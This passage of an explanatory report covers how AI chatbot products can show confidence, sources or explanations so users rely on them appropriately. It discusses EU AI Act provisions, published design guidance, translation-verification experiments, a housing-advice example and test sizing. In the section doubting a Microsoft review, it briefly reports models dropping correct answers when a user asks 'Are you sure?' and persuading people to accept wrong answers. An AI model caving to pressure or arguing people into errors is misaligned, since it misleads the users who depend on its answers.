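The two duties already in force concern where a text comes from. Neither requires a product to be right or to show its confidence, its sources or a reasoning trace, so a chatbot can meet both and still give the voter a wrong deadline in a confident tone. The postponed requirements for high-risk systems are more relevant here. Article 14 of the Act, for example, requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much.

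Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

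artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right, and the amendment does not list a new one. But the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and the rules for that classification now apply only from December 2027. It therefore seems likely that the right will have little practical effect before then, though a court could read the law differently. Other laws may already give people similar rights, including the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions.

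Article 86 requires an account of how the organisation used the AI, and a reasoning trace alone would not provide one. In the hiring example, a useful reply would tell the applicant that the AI recommended rejection based on education and experience, that it had no interview score, and how much weight the manager gave its recommendation. Only the manager knows the last part, so the model can't supply it.

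## How should a product team choose and test a display?

EU law lets a company decide whether to show confidence scores, sources, explanations or none of these with a chatbot's answers. Google, Microsoft and academic researchers have published advice on this choice. Their advice is a useful list of options, but the evidence behind it is uneven, and later experiments have contradicted parts of it.

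### What published guidance recommends

*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a guidebook by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, covers AI products in general. It advises designers to tell users what data the system has, to explain more when the stakes are high, and to explain only what affects a user's decision. It also recommends testing whether a confidence display helps, and leaving it out if it wouldn't change what users do. For example, few people would act differently at 87% confidence than at 85.8%. Labels such as "high" and "low" should come with clear guidance on what to do in each case.

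The chapter's newest reference is from 2019, before chatbots came into wide use. Google PAIR also drew on dozens of Google's own user studies, which outsiders can't assess because Google has not published them. Later experiments support the warning that percentages need context, since people read "85% confident" in at least four ways. They give less support to the advice to give reasons in every high-stakes case, because explanations often led people to accept more wrong answers along with the right ones. The sample questions for user research, such as how much a person trusts a recommendation, measure only attitudes, so they could easily miss the difference between users A and B in the first section.

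In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 review of about 50 papers, Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu recommend four kinds of measure: openness about what the system can and can't do, explanations, signs of uncertainty, and cognitive forcing. They favour explanations that help users check an answer. In one study they cite, people agreed with 61% of a system's wrong answers, but with 47% when they also saw background information from outside the model. In another, a model's critiques of its own summaries helped people find 50% more mistakes. The researchers warn that any of these measures can backfire, and that using all of them at once adds to users' workload.

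Two of the review's suggestions now look doubtful. One is to show the model's step-by-step reasoning, but in the hiring experiment this led people to make less use of information only they had. The other is to encourage users to question the system over several turns. But according to the review itself, models often apologise and abandon a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and later work found that a model arguing for a wrong answer can persuade people to accept it.

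Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, screened 1,781 papers and sorted 60 of them into seven groups by what the designs let users do. Users can check facts, keep control of expert work, understand how the model produces its outputs, learn about the model and shape its behaviour, write with it, judge its reliability from its wording, or protect their personal data. Only four of the 60 papers were mainly about checking facts, compared with 13 about writing with the model. Belosevic says the seven groups still need empirical validation. Most of the designs assume that users already understand AI well, and Belosevic calls for studies of long-term use outside the laboratory. The survey doesn't rank the designs by how well they work.

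### Four questions that narrow the choice

Both companies tell teams to test displays with their own users, but no team can test every display. Four questions can reduce the number of candidates:

1. What does an error cost this user?
2. Can the user check the answer?
3. Does the confidence signal separate right answers from wrong ones on the product's own data?
4. What can the user do after a warning?

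Some errors do more harm than others, even within a single product. A programmer whose code fails at once loses a few minutes, while a faulty security check may go unnoticed for months. A team should therefore answer the first question separately for each type of request. The plain answer may be enough where errors are obvious and do little harm.

The second question covers whether users can judge an answer by its source, as well as whether they can see the source. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*. They showed 306 people source texts beside their translations. Some translations were easy to read but left out part of the content, while others kept more of it. For simple stories, people gave higher ratings to the translations that kept more. For complex literary and philosophical prose, they rated both kinds about equally.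 Each person gave only one overall rating of quality, so some may have noticed the missing content and not minded. Still, the result gives some support to the distinction.

To answer the third question, the team has experts mark a sample of the product's real answers as right or wrong, then checks how many of the errors have low confidence scores, overall and for each topic. If wrong answers score as high as right ones, recalibration won't help, and warnings based on the scores would appear as often on right answers as on wrong ones.

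A warning also needs to give users something else they can do. For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors saw each of her messages in Spanish and in English translation, and chose which of two pictures matched it. Those who knew no Spanish missed even errors that made the English odd, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users often rely on a translation because they don't know what else to do, not because they are confident it is right. A warning alone would not have given them an alternative, but a button to ask a Spanish speaker might have.

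The answers suggest a display to try first:

| What the team finds | First display to test |
|---|---|
| Errors are cheap and users notice them | Plain answer |
| Users can check a claim by reading a sentence or two | Quoted excerpt beside the claim, with a link |
| Checking is slow, but the signal is good | Marks on the few most doubtful claims |
| Users can't check, errors are serious, and the signal is good | No answer in doubtful cases, and a referral to a person |
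| The signal is poor | Sources and error rates by topic, without warnings on single answers |

These are inferences from experiments on separate displays. No study has tested the table as a whole.

### An assistant for housing advice

Suppose a charity runs an assistant that gives tenants 1,000 answers a week, 100 of them wrong. A warning appears on the 150 least certain answers, which include 60 of the wrong ones. Marking 150 answers at random would catch only about 15 errors, so the signal is useful. Checking the marked answers at four minutes each takes 10 hours a week, compared with 67 hours for all 1,000, but misses the other 40 errors.

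Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Of the marked answers, 40% are wrong, so checking them uncovers one error every ten minutes on average. Of the 850 unmarked answers, 4.7% are wrong, so finding an error takes 85 minutes on average. Checking an unmarked answer therefore saves time only if a tenant who acted on a mistake would lose more than 85 minutes. A tenant might not lose that much time over a mistake about hanging shelves, but certainly could over a wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. For questions about eviction, the assistant should show the relevant official text or refer the tenant to an adviser, whether or not the answer is marked.

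The team could also mark more answers. If a lower threshold marked 300 answers and caught 80 errors, the 150 extra checks would take another ten hours and find 20 more errors, or one every half hour. That would be worthwhile if a typical error took up more than 30 minutes of a tenant's time.

So far, the example assumes that tenants check every marked answer. They may check fewer, or take the lack of a warning as a reason not to check. If they check a share m of the marked answers and a share u of the rest, and every check reveals any error, they catch

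60m + 40u

errors a week. Suppose that without warnings tenants would check 40% of all answers, regardless of which were wrong:

| What tenants check | Hours | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66.7 | 100 | 0 |
| 40% of answers, with no warnings | 26.7 | 40 | 60 |
| All marked answers and 40% of the rest | 32.7 | 76 | 24 |
| All marked answers and none of the rest | 10.0 | 60 | 40 |
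| Half the marked answers and 40% of the rest | 27.7 | 46 | 54 |
| Half the marked answers and none of the rest | 5.0 | 30 | 70 |

In the last row, tenants catch ten fewer errors than they would without warnings. They save almost 22 hours, but some may wrongly believe that the warnings protect them. The outcome depends on how often they checked answers before the warnings were introduced. If they had checked only 26%, the rate at which participants opened sources in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, even the last row would be a slight improvement, with 30 errors caught instead of 26. Before introducing the warning, the charity should therefore measure how often tenants check answers.

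Some tenants may discard marked answers instead of checking them. If every tenant did this, they would avoid 60 errors but lose 90 correct answers, so the warning should say what to do next. "Check this date on the council's page", with a link, is better than "low confidence".

### Translation, where users can't read the answer

Someone who translates a message into a language they don't know can't read the result, so a mark on a doubtful word means little to them. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested four kinds of help in this situation. They asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on official COVID-19 information to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, participants decided whether it was safe to share or needed review by someone bilingual. They then saw one of the following and decided again:

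- *Error highlights* marked suspect Spanish words as minor, major or critical errors.
- *Explanations* were a language model's comments on the quality of the translation, limited to fewer than three sentences.
- *Back-translation* was the Spanish text translated back into English by software.
- *Question-answer tables* listed questions about the English original, with one answer taken from the original and another from the back-translation. Colours showed whether the two matched.

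Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. The published counts give these shares of right decisions, before and after the help:

| | Safe translations | Unsafe translations |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% |
| Explanations | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| Question-answer tables | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% |

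Every kind of help significantly improved decisions overall except highlights, which marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read. People with question-answer tables ended with the highest accuracy (76.5%), significantly above the groups with highlights or explanations, but they had also started highest. Overall accuracy rose by 10.6 points with the tables and 11.3 with back-translation, so the experiment doesn't show which of these two is better.

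Explanations helped people stop unsafe translations but also made them hold back safe ones. Out of 180 decisions of each type, explanations led to 28 more right decisions on unsafe translations and seven fewer on safe ones. These effects would cancel out if 20% of translations were unsafe. If the translator were more reliable than that, explanations would lower the share of right decisions. They might still be worthwhile for health information, where sharing a dangerous error is worse than asking for an unnecessary review. Participants rated explanations, back-translation and the tables equally helpful (4.39 out of 5), so a team could not have found the difference from ratings alone.

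Even with the tables, participants would have shared almost a third of the unsafe translations. A user who decides not to share an unsafe translation still has no correct version to send, so a button for requesting a bilingual review is as important as the display.

An earlier experiment shows why a team should look beyond average accuracy. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, gave 65 physicians 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation or an automatic quality rating. The rating classed each translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or missing significant parts.

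The researchers scored each decision on its correctness and the physician's confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality ratings and hardly changed with back-translation (7.9 to 8.6). All the physicians first saw the sentences without help, so some of the gain may come from a second look, but the ratings group also did significantly better than the back-translation group.

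On dangerous errors, back-translation was better. These are the shares of physicians who decided correctly on some of the sentences:

| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Back-translation | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and medicines for epilepsy | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons had drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
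| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The ratings came from a model that judged general translation quality. It gave the label "consistent" to two of the nine translations that carried moderate or greater clinical risk, and a physician who saw only that label had no way to notice the mistake. With a back-translation, the physician could compare two English sentences and apply medical knowledge. Back-translation is also unreliable, as Mehandru and colleagues point out, because translating back into English can add an error that the first translation didn't contain or correct one that it did. The painkiller sentence shows that physicians can miss errors with either kind of help.

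A team that chose by average score would have picked the quality rating. Physicians would have agreed, since they were more confident about using it in their work (2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the translation tool in the other group). Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, though neither experiment tested this. A hospital might, for example, use ratings to send the worst translations to an interpreter and show back-translations for the rest.

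### Planting errors and scoring the results

Most products make too few errors for a short test to include many, so researchers add some deliberately. The product's own past mistakes are the best source, because users may find invented ones easier or harder to notice. For the housing assistant, experts could collect 50 wrong answers from real use, note which had received warnings, and mix them with right answers on similar topics. Researchers should use these errors only in a test that participants have agreed to join, never in live advice to tenants, and should give participants the corrections at the end.

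The test needs one group that sees plain answers and another that sees the new display. A third group could see the same number of warnings, placed on randomly chosen answers. If this group did as well as the group with real warnings, the benefit would come from general caution and not from the signal. Some of the planted errors should have no warning, so the team can see whether users overlook them more often when other answers have warnings.

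A team should score agreement with correct advice separately from error recovery, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Questionnaires can't replace either score. In the test of *PaperTrail*, users' trust in the model fell, but their reliance on it did not clearly change. One possible reason the paper gives is that the display raised trust for some users and lowered it for others, so a team should look at individual results as well as averages.

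It also helps to estimate how much a display could improve users' accuracy at best. On the law-school questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Better choices between the two answers could have added at most 16 points, and any further gain would have required new information, such as a source.

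### How many answers does a test need?

Suppose users recover from 20% of the assistant's errors, and the team hopes that a new display will raise this to 35%. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the display makes no difference, which is the significance level. The number of wrong answers that each group must see is then

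n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.275. This gives

n = (1.238 + 0.523)² / 0.15² ≈ 138

Only wrong answers count towards this number. If the product is right 95% of the time, each group has to see about 138 / 0.05 = 2,760 answers.

The housing assistant is wrong more often, so 1,380 answers per group would be enough. With 1,000 answers a week split between two groups, collecting them would take about three weeks. But someone would have to check all 2,760 answers to find the wrong ones, which would take 184 hours at four minutes each. Planting errors would avoid this work. If each participant saw 20 answers, five of them wrong, 28 people per group would see 140 wrong answers.

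That number is too low, because some people are more careful than others and tend to catch more errors. Five answers from one person therefore provide less information than one answer from each of five people. To correct for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of wrong answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and each group needs about 250 wrong answers, or 50 people. Making a quarter of the answers wrong also makes people more wary, so the team should then run a smaller test at the normal error rate.

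A test of this size can easily miss a loss that cancels the gain. If a product is correct 95% of the time, raising error recovery by 15 points adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points to overall accuracy. A fall of 0.8 points in agreement with correct advice would cancel that gain. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89.2% with the same power takes about 23,000 correct answers per group. 2,760 answers include only 2,622 correct ones, enough to detect a fall of about 2.4 points. Finding no significant loss of agreement would therefore not show that the display had improved accuracy.

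Few teams can run a test with 23,000 answers per group. A team with a smaller test can report the largest drop in agreement consistent with its data, and decide in advance how many rejected right answers it would accept for each error caught. The acceptable number depends on what users do after rejecting an answer. A tenant who doubts a correct eviction deadline and looks it up loses four minutes, but one who gives up on contesting the eviction may lose their home.

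### Following users over time and comparing groups

A single session can't show whether people stop noticing a warning. Each week, the charity could record the shares of marked and unmarked answers that tenants check (m and u in the formula above). If m fell from 100% in the first week to 50% in the eighth, the warning would help tenants catch 30 errors a week instead of 60, even though the signal had not changed. Logs of opened links would miss some checks, because tenants may also search elsewhere or phone an adviser.

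Users' confidence can also grow faster than their ability to check answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed participants over three rounds. On one complex problem, their confidence in solutions made with AI rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, without a matching improvement in their own problem-solving. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found only limited evidence that reliance grew from one conversation to the next. They also found that even first-time users trusted the models highly. A test should show participants the correct answer after each question only if the product does too, because this feedback can change how much they rely on later answers.

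Longer studies can also show that designers' expectations are wrong. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 drivers for ride and delivery apps a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Showing a range instead of a single figure raised trust, although the researchers had expected it to lower trust by making errors more visible. Hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. Trust and willingness to rely also depended on how accurate the estimates seemed. Drivers could compare an estimate with what they earned, but a tenant asking about the law may never get such feedback.

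Teams need separate results for novices and experts because the two groups bring different knowledge to the same display. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, in the conversations without feedback, models changed people's minds 89% of the time when people had been unsure of their answer and 44% of the time when they had been confident. In the museum study, visitors with strong Spanish noticed every type of error, while those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings. Only 36 of the 452 visitors had strong Spanish, so an average over all visitors would have given little information about them.

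The charity should therefore test its display with both tenants and housing advisers. An adviser who knows the eviction rules may catch an error that the display hasn't marked, and may find the warnings distracting. A tenant might need the warning, the official text and an adviser's phone number to catch the same error. If the results differ, the charity can give the two groups different displays.
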